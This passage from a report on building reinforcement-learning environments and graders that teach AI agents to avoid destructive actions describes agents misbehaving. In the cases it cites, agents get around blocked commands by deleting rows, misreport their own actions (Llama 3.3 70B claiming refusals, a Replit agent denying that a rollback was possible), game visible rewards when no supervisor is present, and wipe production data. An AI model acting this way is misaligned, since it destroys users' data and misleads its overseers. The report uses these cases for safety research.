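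According to the same card, OpenAI tested and released previous models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. Earlier avoidance scores may therefore reflect the prompts as well as the training, and Sol's lower score may be partly due to their removal. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 wiped some users' home directories after its release.

### What the grader looks at

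A grader can compare the state of the system before and after the rollout, search the agent's commands for forbidden patterns, or have another language model judge the transcript. The table shows how some simple graders would score five ways of handling the migration. The forbidden-command grader gives 0 to any rollout in which the agent types `DROP`.

| What the agent does | Column exists | Tables intact | No forbidden command | Column exists and tables intact |
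|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `make migrate` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the database, then runs only the column script | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries `make migrate` on a copy, drops the copy, then runs only the column script | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs the column script after asking permission for each of 20 harmless commands | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State comparison is the most reliable way to detect damage, provided it covers enough of the state. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) saves the whole database after each run, matches rows by their identifiers, and ignores columns that vary between runs, such as timestamps. One task requires the agent to stop until a board has approved an irreversible change. Three models caused damage in 20 runs of this task, but the original benchmark's checks passed 18 of them because the checks covered only two fields and the agents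 had altered others.

Kaya and colleagues protect every 50th row with a "legal hold". The grader keeps a fingerprint of each protected row's original fields, so a migration that adds a column doesn't count as damage. An agent that deletes ten rows at random has only about an 18% chance of deleting a protected one. The researchers added a broader measure when they found runs that had deleted production rows without touching any protected row.

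Graders can also raise false alarms. In one run, an agent renamed the orders table with every row intact, and the grader counted the table as lost. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) detects unrequested deletions by comparing lists of files, but running a program can alter data files as a side effect, so people inspected such cases by hand to see what the agent had intended. Manual inspection is feasible for a benchmark but hardly for a training run with hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

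The grader must also account for the amount of damage. Khurdi's severity labels depend on the kind of operation, so a run that reassigned 189 cases outside its task still counted as low severity. An agent trained on these labels would have no reason to stop after the first reassignment, the same flaw as in a penalty that is no larger for a hundred broken vases than for one.

If the score measures only preservation, an agent can game state comparison by doing nothing. It can also destroy things the grader doesn't compare without lowering its score, such as dump files on disk when the snapshot covers only the database. An agent that runs a script without reading it gets the same score as one that reads it first if the script happens to be harmless, because comparing end states doesn't distinguish luck from caution.

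Command matching registers failed attempts and shows which step was the mistake. But the text of a command often does not reveal its effect, as with `make migrate`. Kaya and colleagues tested lists of forbidden patterns as a guard in front of three databases. The stricter list stopped every mistaken table drop but only half of the mass deletions, and it never stopped a staging cleanup that was running against production. The researchers wrote the list and the mistakes together, so the list would probably do worse against mistakes they had not thought of.

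Agents also switch commands when one is blocked. In the free-space task, database permissions stopped some agents from dropping or emptying a table, and they deleted rows from it instead. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Nobody had trained these models to get around the block. Reinforcement learning with a list of forbidden commands would favour such substitutions whenever they scored better.

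Matching also penalises legitimate work. In one control task, the user had asked for a deletion, and the same study's measure of attempted damage flagged 90% of the trials.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* labels each tool by whether it only reads, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible, so the grader doesn't rely on matching text. A program then replays the rollout and checks, among other rules, that the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand. This works for a fixed set of office tools but not for a command line, where a single tool can do almost anything. An agent could also satisfy the confirmation rule by asking about everything, so the grader must penalize needless questions. The penalty for refusing also needs care. In the same study, refusal examples in public training data cut a small model's score on one part of a tool-use benchmark from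 88.0 to 31.4, because it learned not to call tools at all.

A judging model is useful for deciding whether a question or a refusal was needless, because this is often a matter of judgement. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses one to decide whether a refusal was justified, but only where fixed checks of policy and authorisation can't settle it. For unsafe actions, its judge has to rely on the evidence provided, cite the step where the action occurred, and choose "ambiguous" if the evidence is insufficient.

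An agent can mislead a judge because it writes much of the text the judge reads. In 12 of 16 runs of Khurdi's approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A judge that relied on those statements would have scored all 12 runs as safe. This behavior was largely confined to one model, but training against such a judge could make it common by reinforcing reassuring sentences that raise the score. Agents' reports can also be inadequate without being deceptive. In Kaya and colleagues' trials where damage occurred, at least a fifth of the agents left no usable account of what they had done, mostly because they ran out of turns.

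A sensible grader for the migration would therefore compare states to establish the damage and use a separate test for the column. It would show a judge the measured changes and the transcript, and ask only whether the agent's questions were reasonable. The command record could help identify the step that caused the damage.

Developers can test such a grader before any agent trains against it. Kaya and colleagues injected known damage into every database system and required the grader to detect it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a coding benchmark, tests its grader with 20 kinds of cheating that must score 0 and five unusual but legitimate variants that must score 1. The cheating includes altered tests and code written to recognise the grader. A later scan of 26,355 agent runs found no confirmed case of an agent defeating the grader. For the migration environment, the five rows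 of the table above would make a reasonable minimum set of tests. They would show that the last grader gives full marks to an agent that asks 20 needless questions.

### When the agent rarely triggers the hazard

Even a perfect grader teaches nothing about a hazard that no rollout in a group triggers, because GRPO then has no difference to learn from. If a share *p* of rollouts is destructive, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least one is

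$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each rollout has a probability *p* = 2% of being destructive, about 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one destructive rollout. With *p* = 0.1%, 1.6% do, so in a run of 1,000 groups, about 984 contain none. Training on those groups can still make the agent less cautious, because if checking lowers the score by a few points, training favors the rollouts that skipped it.

When a destructive rollout occurs, the correction is strong. If 15 rollouts score 1 and one scores 0, the versions of GRPO that divide by the spread give the destructive rollout an advantage of −3.9 and each of the others about +0.26. But these corrections become rarer as training succeeds. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.9% rate of destructive rollouts in the workplace tests, 38% of groups of 16 would contain one. GPT-6 Astra had none, so it would learn little from the same tasks, although a rate that rounds to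 zero can still matter across millions of real sessions.

Larger groups are an expensive solution. At 0.1%, a group needs almost 700 rollouts for an even chance of including one destructive one.

Choosing tasks on which the agent sometimes fails is more efficient. In Khurdi's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one of 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. The average rate over all 20 tasks was less than 1%, but on that one task, 93% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a destructive one. Finding such tasks requires repeated runs, because a single run of this one would show no damage 84% of the time. No task in the study led to damage on every run, which suits training with GRPO because it needs both outcomes.

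Developers can also start rollouts close to the dangerous decision. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains a model to run a simulated business by replaying the first 60 to 85 days from a record, then running four rollouts from the same state. In the migration example, each rollout could begin when the agent has found the scripts and is about to run one. This avoids generating many uneventful steps, but the agent practises only the final decision and not the habits that lead up to it. A stronger temptation would also raise the rate, but may make the environment less like real work.

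### When safe behaviour is the rare kind

If 98% of rollouts are destructive, only 28% of groups of 16 contain a safe rollout to learn from. Çağatan and Zhao had a similar problem when they used GRPO, with groups of four, to train models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds.

In one world, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the visible score rose to about 40 and the hidden score to about 25. In two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the visible score reached about 25 and the hidden score about 10. The models had settled on the short path and, according to the paper, never discovered the safe one.

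In another world, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models moved back and forth over one arrow. The visible score settled at about 22, and the hidden score, which measures real progress around the track, settled near 0. Completing laps would have brought the hidden score to about 50. Before training, the models did poorly in both worlds and showed no such gap between the visible and hidden scores, so training produced the gap.

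Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' competence. A model that can read the map goes straight for the nearest reward, so the rollouts in a group are much the same, and GRPO reinforces the best of a narrow selection. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, a bonus for varied choices, and scoring individual steps, but none of these fixed the problem. With the exploration prompts, models still settled on the short path, only later.

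This explanation is convincing for the boat, because laps would also have earned more visible points. It is less convincing for the supervisor world, because the short path earns more when no supervisor is present, so a model that had found the safe path would still have had a reason to abandon it. More exploration cannot make up for a grader that does not penalize the harm. Models of every size improved steadily in a world where visible reward and safety coincided and the only difficulty was a changed map. The experiments are small, and the largest model's runs in the supervisor and boat worlds stopped before they had converged. The results still suggest that a developer should check, before training, that the agent sometimes finds the safe route by itself. If it never does, a few demonstrations of that route may be necessary first.

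### Faults that teach the wrong lesson

The harness, the software that runs the environment and passes results to the agent, can also produce losses that the agent did not cause. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, describes faults she has seen repeatedly in years of reading rollouts, including work on Google's Gemini models. Her evidence is her own experience rather than controlled comparison.

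Her main example is stale data after an action. A sales agent updates a customer record, the simulated customer database returns the old version from a cache, and the agent makes a reasonable decision based on wrong information. The grader penalises the agent, which learns to avoid the correct procedure. The migration environment could fail in the same way. The agent correctly runs only the column script, but a cached description of the table omits the new column. The agent concludes that the script has failed, runs `make migrate`, and loses the three tables. Over many rollouts, it would learn that the careful method doesn't work.

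An incomplete reset penalises the agent for damage from an earlier rollout, for example if `refunds` is already missing when the agent starts. Kaya and colleagues recorded what is most likely a related fault in a task that involved only reading. A database lost all its contents, although none of the agent's statements could have deleted them. The harness had probably restarted the server, which came back empty. In training, such an episode would penalise the agent for reading data.

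Other faults on Auriel W's list would make an agent reckless. Some harnesses return a default value instead of an error when a call times out. A database copy that never finished would then look like a successful backup, and the agent would have no reason to verify its backups. Some harnesses offer tools that do not exist in production. If the environment has a one-step restore command and the real server doesn't, the agent learns to delete first and repair later. Rounding the reward can remove the small difference between a rollout where the agent checked and one where it was lucky.

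She recommends that the harness stop with an error as soon as something breaks, and that developers exclude the affected episodes, since losing an episode is better than learning from a false one. If an environment fails more than 5% of the time, she says, developers should fix the harness before they blame the model. That threshold is too lenient for rare hazards. If the agent destroys something in 2% of rollouts and the harness loses data by itself in another 5%, most of the penalties for lost data go to agents that did nothing wrong.

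## How can records of real outages be turned into training hazards?

The migration hazard in the previous section is easy to invent because the danger is in the text of the script. Real outages tend to come from combinations of causes that few developers would think of. After a serious outage, a company often publishes a postmortem, a report that covers the trigger, the hidden conditions that made it worse, how staff noticed and recovered, and what the company will change.

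A developer can turn a postmortem into an environment in six steps:

1. Rebuild the system as it stood shortly before the error, while the operator could still have avoided it.
2. List what the operator could have found out at that moment, and set aside what investigators learned later.
3. Keep the signals that misled the operator, including the irrelevant ones.
4. Define at least one safe route that finishes the job.
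5. Define the loss in a form that a grader can measure.
6. Vary the names, tools and layout while keeping the chain of causes.

### GitLab, 31 January 2017

In 2017 the database behind GitLab, a code-hosting website, ran on two servers. The primary handled all the traffic, and the secondary kept a live copy in case the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how a surge of load that evening left the secondary too far behind to catch up. To fix this, engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy the database from the primary again with a program called `pg_basebackup`.

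An engineer emptied the directory, but the program hung without a useful message. The team raised a connection limit, fixed a second setting that then stopped the database from restarting, and tried again. The program still hung. At about 23:30 UTC the engineer guessed that the failed attempts had left stray files and emptied the directory again, but on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two. By then only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained, according to the first notes GitLab published.

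The daily backups turned out not to exist. The backup program had been failing because it was too old for the database, and the receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting the failures. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that the same engineer had made six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying it back took about 18 hours. The company permanently lost everything that users had written to the database since the snapshot, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

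The developer must first choose when the episode starts. If it starts at 23:30, only one command is left, and the agent has no reason to be on the wrong machine. If it starts at 23:00, when the copying is broken, the agent can reach the engineer's position through its own actions.

Even then, an agent may not make the engineer's mistake. A person can confuse two terminal windows, but an agent whose tool requires a server name with every command is unlikely to slip in that way. A closer equivalent is a single shell that stays connected between commands. The agent has to visit the primary to raise the connection limit, and if it forgets to disconnect, its next deletion happens there. The shell's prompt should not show the server's name. (GitLab listed clearer prompts among its fixes, which suggests that the old ones were easy to mix up.)

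The second step is to separate what the engineer could have known at the time from what became clear only in hindsight. The engineer could have identified the server by running `hostname` or by checking the size of the directory, since he expected a few stray files and the primary held 300 gigabytes. But he could hardly have known that `pg_basebackup` normally prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data. A colleague who knew this was away, and neither GitLab's internal instructions nor the program's manual made it clear. A grader should therefore not penalise an agent for failing to diagnose the silence, only for responding to it badly.

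GitLab traced the causes back further, to spam and to a background job that was deleting an employee's account because a troll had reported it for abuse. Both belong in the environment as background load because they were part of what occupied the team that night, even though knowing about them would not have helped the engineer pick the right server.

| Fact in the postmortem | What the developer builds | Becomes |
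|---|---|---|
| The primary held 300 GB and the secondary almost nothing | A small live database in one container and a nearly empty directory in another | Files |
| The daily backups had been failing | A backup script that calls the wrong version, and an empty storage bucket | Files |
| A six-hour-old snapshot existed by chance | A copy of the database without its latest rows | Files |
| The servers were easy to confuse | A shell that stays connected and does not show the server's name | Tool |
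| `pg_basebackup` waited silently | The real program, or a wrapper that delays its output | Tool |
| Spam kept the database busy | A script that writes new rows throughout the rollout and logs them | Tool |
| The secondary needed a fresh copy | A check that the secondary matches the primary | Scoring |
| Projects, comments and accounts disappeared | A comparison of the primary's rows with the log | Scoring |
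| The site was down for about 18 hours | A deduction for downtime, smaller than the one for lost rows | Scoring |

The agent can proceed safely by checking which server it is on, waiting for the program to start copying, or renaming the directory instead of deleting it. Renaming the wrong directory would still take the site down, but the data would survive. Refusing to delete anything is not a safe route, because the job began with a necessary deletion. The engineer emptied a data directory twice within the same hour, once correctly and once disastrously, so the postmortem also provides a control case. In some versions of the environment, the shell should be on the secondary, with real stray files to remove, so that an agent cannot score well by always avoiding the command.

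The loss depends heavily on the snapshots. GitLab's automatic snapshot ran at 01:00, so without the engineer's lucky extra one the company would have lost about 22 hours of data instead of six. It now takes snapshots every hour, and the same mistake would cost at most an hour's data. If the developer varies the age of the latest snapshot, the penalty for the same command varies with it, and the agent can find out the age before it acts. An agent that makes a fresh snapshot first should lose almost nothing. (The postmortem itself is inexact here, since it ends the period of lost data at 23:30 in one place and at midnight in another. The environment's own log avoids the problem.)

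In the last step, the code host might become a clinic, PostgreSQL might become MySQL, and `db1` should sometimes be the secondary. The chain of causes stays the same: a stalled repair requires a deletion, two targets look alike, and the backups that everyone relies on are missing.

### Atlassian, April 2022

GitLab's engineer ran a suitable command on the wrong machine, whereas staff at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, ran a script with the wrong list of identifiers. They meant to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites, but the team that requested the removal supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app. The deletion API accepted either kind and gave no warning. The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes (Atlassian, 2022).

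In the Atlassian case, an agent trained only on versions of the GitLab case would run `hostname`, confirm that it was on the correct server and carry on. Atlassian's misleading signals were also more credible, because they came from the company's own safety checks. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which operation it called but not the identifiers. A test in staging missed the error because those identifiers did not exist there. The first production run removed the app from 30 sites without any side effects, but it used identifiers from before the mix-up. Successful trial runs in a training environment should sometimes mislead the agent in this way, so that it learns to draw its trial from the batch it is about to process.

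For the hazard to be fair, the developer has to provide the evidence, which is a lookup that shows whether an identifier belongs to an app or a site. The script itself offered a second safe route. According to a company statement quoted by TechRadar (2022), the script could either mark items for deletion, which staff could reverse, or delete them permanently, and staff ran it in the permanent mode.

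The loss differs too. No Atlassian customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some had no access for up to 14 days. A grader that checked only whether the data could be recovered would score this outage as almost harmless. The company knew how to restore one site but had no process for restoring hundreds, and its first method took about 70 steps. If staff restore sites one after another, the last customer waits for all the others, so deleting ten sites causes 55 times as much total downtime as deleting one. The penalty should therefore rise faster than the number of sites deleted.

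Working in small batches would have limited the damage. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started, by which time it would have deleted about 300 sites if it ran at a steady pace. Atlassian's monitoring did not flag the deletions because they followed a standard workflow, and the formal response began 16 minutes after the last deletion. A training environment can deliver a similar complaint partway through the job. An agent that pauses between batches can read it and stop, while an agent that has launched one long command may read it too late.

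The fixes listed at the end of a postmortem are useful mainly for showing what a training environment should leave out. By November 2022, Atlassian had cut the number of services that could delete sites and was preparing to delay site deletions. An environment with these safeguards would no longer contain the hazard. GitLab concentrated on faster recovery and clearer server labels. It argued that replacing `rm` with something safer would prevent only one of the many ways to lose data. The same objection applies to training an agent to be careful with `rm`.

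### What agents' own accidents add

Postmortems of human errors don't show which mistakes agents make. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files, a mistake that a person working by hand would be less likely to make. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. A developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy.

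The mirror contained 614 junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the mirror. The developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the local Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The script had finished by the time the agent reported that it had broken something.

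This hazard has the right structure for training because deleting the mirror was part of the job. The agent could have detected the danger from a Windows directory listing, which marks junctions, or from a dry run, which would have listed more than seven times as many files as the mirror held. It could also have renamed the old mirror and built the new one beside it. In a Linux version, replacing the junctions with ordinary symbolic links would remove the danger, because `rm -rf` deletes such a link without following it. A bind mount, which makes one folder appear at a second location, would preserve the danger.

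The articles about this case rely on one developer's account. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the developer has since deleted the original Reddit post, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* draws on TechRadar. Having only one account is a serious problem for estimating how often agents cause such damage. It matters less for building a hazard, because whoever builds it can check in minutes whether a cleanup script follows junctions, regardless of what happened on the developer's computer.

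The AI Incident Database, a public collection, describes similar accidents in *AI agent system users* and in *Incident 1424*.

| Incident | The agent's work | Misleading feature | What the agent destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1719 (September 2026) | Refreshing a project mirror | Junctions that looked like folders | Live project files and Git history |
| 1672 (July 2026) | Preparing data for local tests | A test setting that contained the live database's address | A production table of users and the tables linked to it |
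| 1676 (July 2026) | Repairing a database's structure | The live database's address in the place meant for a disposable one | All 22 tables, most of which the developer later recovered or rebuilt |
| 1424 | Managing cloud servers with the program Terraform | An outdated file listing what Terraform controlled | A course platform's servers, database and snapshots |

Each deletion would have been reasonable if the name, address or list had referred to what it appeared to. The same is true of the deletions at GitLab and Atlassian. Many training hazards could follow this pattern, with a label that points to one of two targets and an agent that can find out which by checking where it leads. In half the environments, an address labeled as a test database should lead to one. The pattern may look more common than it is, because a mistaken address is easy to explain in a short report.

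A harmful command can look correct even when read carefully. In the support thread *Critical incident*, a user reported that a Cursor agent had deleted a local Documents folder. Cursor's staff replied that the command contained brackets and parentheses, which two Windows command interpreters handle inconsistently, so a small quoting error can make a command delete from the wrong location. An environment based on this case should therefore reward the agent for listing the files a command would delete before running it.

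Accidents caused by agents are usually better documented than human ones because the software keeps the exact commands and their output, whereas GitLab had to reconstruct what its engineer was thinking. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent's written reasoning can help to identify the cause, although it cites evidence that penalising bad intentions in that reasoning can teach models to hide them. An agent's later account of the accident is less reliable. When an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a database in 2025, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported. A developer who believed the agent would have wrongly made the deletion irreversible in the training environment.

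### Collections of incident reports

*3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the largest collection, *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, which contains 3,607 complaints that users posted on GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorted the complaints into 14 overlapping categories and rated their severity. It classed 622 of them (17.2%) as destructive, meaning that the agent had deleted, overwritten or corrupted files, data or infrastructure.

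These figures are weak evidence of how often agents destroy data, because the compilers did not verify that every report was genuine and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. The collection also mixes coding agents with other kinds. Across all categories, 78.8% of the incidents were negligible or minor, 17.1% had significant recovery costs, and 3.4%, or about 120 reports, involved severe or irreversible harm. Vaughan calls destructive actions the main cause of the recovery costs but does not break the severity ratings down by category, so it is unclear how many of the 622 reports describe a lasting loss.

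The collection is more useful as a source of hazards. A developer could search the 622 reports for those that give the command, the file layout and the consequences, then group them by mechanism. The developer would get one family of environments from several hundred complaints about the same mistaken cleanup, and might get another from a single unusual report if they can reproduce it.

Other collections define incidents differently. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, each scored by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed. The list is a poor guide to honest mistakes, because it would exclude an agent that deleted files through a junction it hadn't noticed. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident*, a vendor-run registry, separates real harm from demonstrations and includes near misses.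 Its entries are useful leads to original sources, but its totals do not measure risk.

Short database entries can also be out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists all the backups as lost, although Railway later recovered the data.

### What the records leave out

Companies choose which outages to publish. GitLab streamed its recovery on YouTube, and Atlassian cites openness as a company value, but a firm that fears lawsuits may publish nothing. Outages that customers never notice also rarely get a public report. A set of environments built only from postmortems would therefore contain too many large, visible failures at software companies and too few everyday losses, such as a lost spreadsheet.

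Records of near misses are even scarcer. If GitLab's engineer had looked at the server's name before pressing Enter, there would have been no outage and no postmortem. A record of that moment would be valuable to a developer because it would show what a careful person notices in time. Without such records, the developer has to guess which evidence is visible enough to notice, and hindsight will affect the guess. Anyone who has read the postmortem knows that the directory is on the wrong server, but the engineer had been dealing for hours with spam, failed restarts and a program that gave no explanation. An environment that reproduces only the two servers and the deletion is much easier because it leaves out those other problems.

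Developers can correct for this by testing the hazard on people who don't know the case and on agents that haven't trained on it. If no agent deletes the wrong directory in 100 rollouts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but the hazard is probably too obvious to train on efficiently. Restoring some of the distractions is better than making the instructions more misleading, because the distractions were present during the real outage.

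Language models' training data probably includes accounts of the famous outages. GitLab's, for example, is described in its postmortem, in news articles such as InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017), and in collections of postmortems used for teaching and reference. A model that sees `db1`, `db2` and a `pg_basebackup` command that prints nothing may remember the outcome. A developer can test for this by comparing the agent's behavior in a faithful copy of the outage and in a version with the same causes but different names, software and business. If the agent checks the server only in the faithful copy, its caution there comes from memory. Obscure incidents are safer material because models are less likely to remember them, even though their documentation is less detailed.

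### Benchmarks that start with a fault

Another approach is to run real software, break something on purpose and ask an agent to repair it. *SREGym* (2026) does this for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Microsoft's AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench are similar, earlier benchmarks. Because developers inject the fault themselves, they know exactly what caused the failure and can repeat it for as many rollouts as training requires.

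SREGym aims to represent the difficulties of real production systems with high fidelity, but lists more varied noise, a wider range of faults and failure modes, and more kinds of system as improvements still to make. Noise matters particularly for destructive hazards. At GitLab, the spam and the silent program led the engineer to the deletion. A simulated fault with clean symptoms could reproduce the broken copying accurately but omit the reason anyone would empty the directory twice.

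These benchmarks also begin after the damage has happened, while a training hazard needs damage that the agent can still prevent. A repair task can include such a hazard, as when GitLab lost data while repairing a lesser fault. A developer could take a fault from SREGym, add data worth keeping and a tempting but destructive repair, then check that the service works again and compare the system's state before and after the repair. SREGym's developers propose adapting it for reinforcement learning training as the next step.

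## Can a language model stand in for the production system?

SREGym breaks real software, which works for anything a developer can install. But outside developers can't install a copy of Railway, or of many other cloud services where an agent can do irreversible damage. One substitute is an emulator, a language model that takes the agent's commands and writes what the service might have returned. Because the commands never reach the real service, the agent can't delete anything real.

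Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. They wanted to find dangerous behaviour without first building every tool that an agent might misuse. One language model simulated the tools and another checked the transcript for failures. In an adversarial mode, the emulator also chose circumstances likely to make the agent fail. The benchmark had 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. Human judges concluded that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid failures in the real world. That is accurate enough for finding failures, because a person can discard the false alarms, but an agent trained in the emulator would also learn from the other 31%.

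*OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a typical emulator setup. A developer writes rules for how the environment behaves, a list of tools (usually about five), a starting state, and notes on what each part of the state means, for instance that remaining stock falls after each booking. At every step, the emulator receives this material along with the history so far and the agent's latest call, then writes the response.

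In the disk example, the starting state would mention that `old_export` holds the only copy of last year's orders. When the agent asks for a directory listing, the emulator writes one with made-up dates and sizes. If the agent then deletes the folder, the emulator returns an empty response, because a real shell would print nothing. The deletion is recorded only as a command in the history, and every later listing has to be consistent with it.

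Emulating a production system can require a language model to work out what a program would do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which covers seven domains including terminals and software engineering, gives an example in which the agent runs a Python script. The emulator has to infer from the size of the script's arrays that the script will run out of memory, and then write the error message.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

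The most elaborate emulator that a leading laboratory has described was built for forecasting rather than training. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI takes a recorded conversation with a released model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next response. Graders then count how often the unreleased model misbehaves.

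This is simple for a chatbot. But a coding agent's session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services, and the state of those systems at the time usually can't be fully rebuilt. Giving the new model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the exercise is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a language model to simulate the tools, and gives it four aids. The right-hand column below is inferred from the design, not from a test that OpenAI reports.

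| Aid | What it contributes | What it implies for a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The codebase in a container, exactly as it stood, including untracked files | The simulator can run commands that need no network or outside state and return the true output | Deleting a local file really deletes it, inside the container |
| The original session | Identical calls get identical results, including temporary failures | Little help if the original agent never deleted anything |
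| A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions | Examples of what each tool's responses look like | Shows the wording of a confirmation, but not what this deletion would have destroyed |
| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can look up what a call would probably have returned | The real item still exists, so a later look-up can contradict the simulated deletion |

To test realism, the researchers gave a judging model the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one recorded and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the simulator were indistinguishable from reality, the judge would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports 42%, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

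Suppose the judge recognises some simulated endings with certainty and picks at random in the remaining pairs. Then 42% means it recognised 16% of the simulated endings, and 11.6% means it recognised 77%. The drop from 49.5% to 42% needn't mean the simulator got worse, since the judge and the model under test both changed. The earlier figure may also overstate how realistic the simulator was, because the researchers had tuned its prompt over eight rounds against a judge of the same kind.

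The test measures whether a session looks real, not whether the simulated results are correct. If an agent looks for a backup before deleting a cloud volume, a response that lists one is plausible whether or not the backup existed. An average over ordinary coding sessions also reveals little about the rare ones in which an agent destroys something outside the container.

Williams and colleagues also used ChatGPT conversations to measure the error in their forecasts. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for a trick in which the model used its browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers then ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, so that any difference from real use had to come from the simulated environment rather than from changes in what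 users asked for. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers mainly suspect a difference in the software that generated the responses, which they have since fixed, so the result doesn't measure the tool simulator's accuracy, though it does show how far an imperfect environment can distort a rare behaviour.

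A forecast can still be accurate despite some of these errors. OpenAI compares two models in the same simulation, so a fault that affects both equally largely cancels out. Faults don't cancel out this way in training, because the agent's weights change in response to whatever the environment rewards, including behavior it rewards only because of a fault.

### Agents trained in emulated worlds

Developers nevertheless train agents in simulations run by language models. *CM2* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to reinforcement learning with tools, because real services take so much engineering to maintain. There is fairly good evidence that such simulations can teach competence.

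In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on recorded sessions to act as the environment. Their system, DreamGym, gives this emulator the task, the history and the most similar steps from past sessions. The emulator reasons about what the agent's action would cause, then writes the next state and the reward. When the agent only sometimes succeeds at a task, the emulator also writes harder variants of it. The table shows success rates on the original benchmark software for one of the agents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO.

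| Benchmark | Trained on 80,000 real steps | Trained only in emulation | Emulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (buying products online) | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena (working copies of websites) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Emulation alone roughly matched real training on WebShop and did slightly worse on ALFWorld. It helped most on WebArena, where real training is slow and resets are unreliable, and cut training effort to between a fifth and a third. But success rates on WebArena were still only 9.1% to 14.5% across three models and two training methods. The combination in the last column looks the most useful, since a short period on real software can correct some of the errors learned from the emulator.

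Chen and colleagues argue that training needs experience that is diverse, informative and causally grounded, not a perfectly realistic environment. Their results support the need for causal grounding. When they removed the emulator's reasoning about consequences, the agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8%.

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used OpenAI's o4-mini, unmodified, both to simulate a set of office applications and to decide whether the agent had finished its task. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in this simulation did better than the same model trained in the real environment. It succeeded on 64.7% of tasks involving two applications, against 60.8%, and on 34.5% of tasks involving three, against 28.6%.

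According to the researchers, when the agent made a mistake in a calendar, the real software returned a short, fixed error message. The emulator explained the problem, for instance that the appointment overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected itself. Such explanations help teach calendar skills, but on a server, `rm -rf` prints no explanation when it deletes the wrong files. An agent trained with an emulator that points out problems may learn to act first and wait to be told about its mistakes.

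All these results measure whether agents finished their tasks, so an agent could score well and still have learned to delete carelessly, as it could under the grader that checked only for free disk space. Replacing the emulator with code doesn't guarantee broad skill either. *Agent-World* (2026) found that agents trained in earlier code-built environments improved across many tests but remained clearly weak at some services, including GitHub and Notion.

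### Deleted files that reappear

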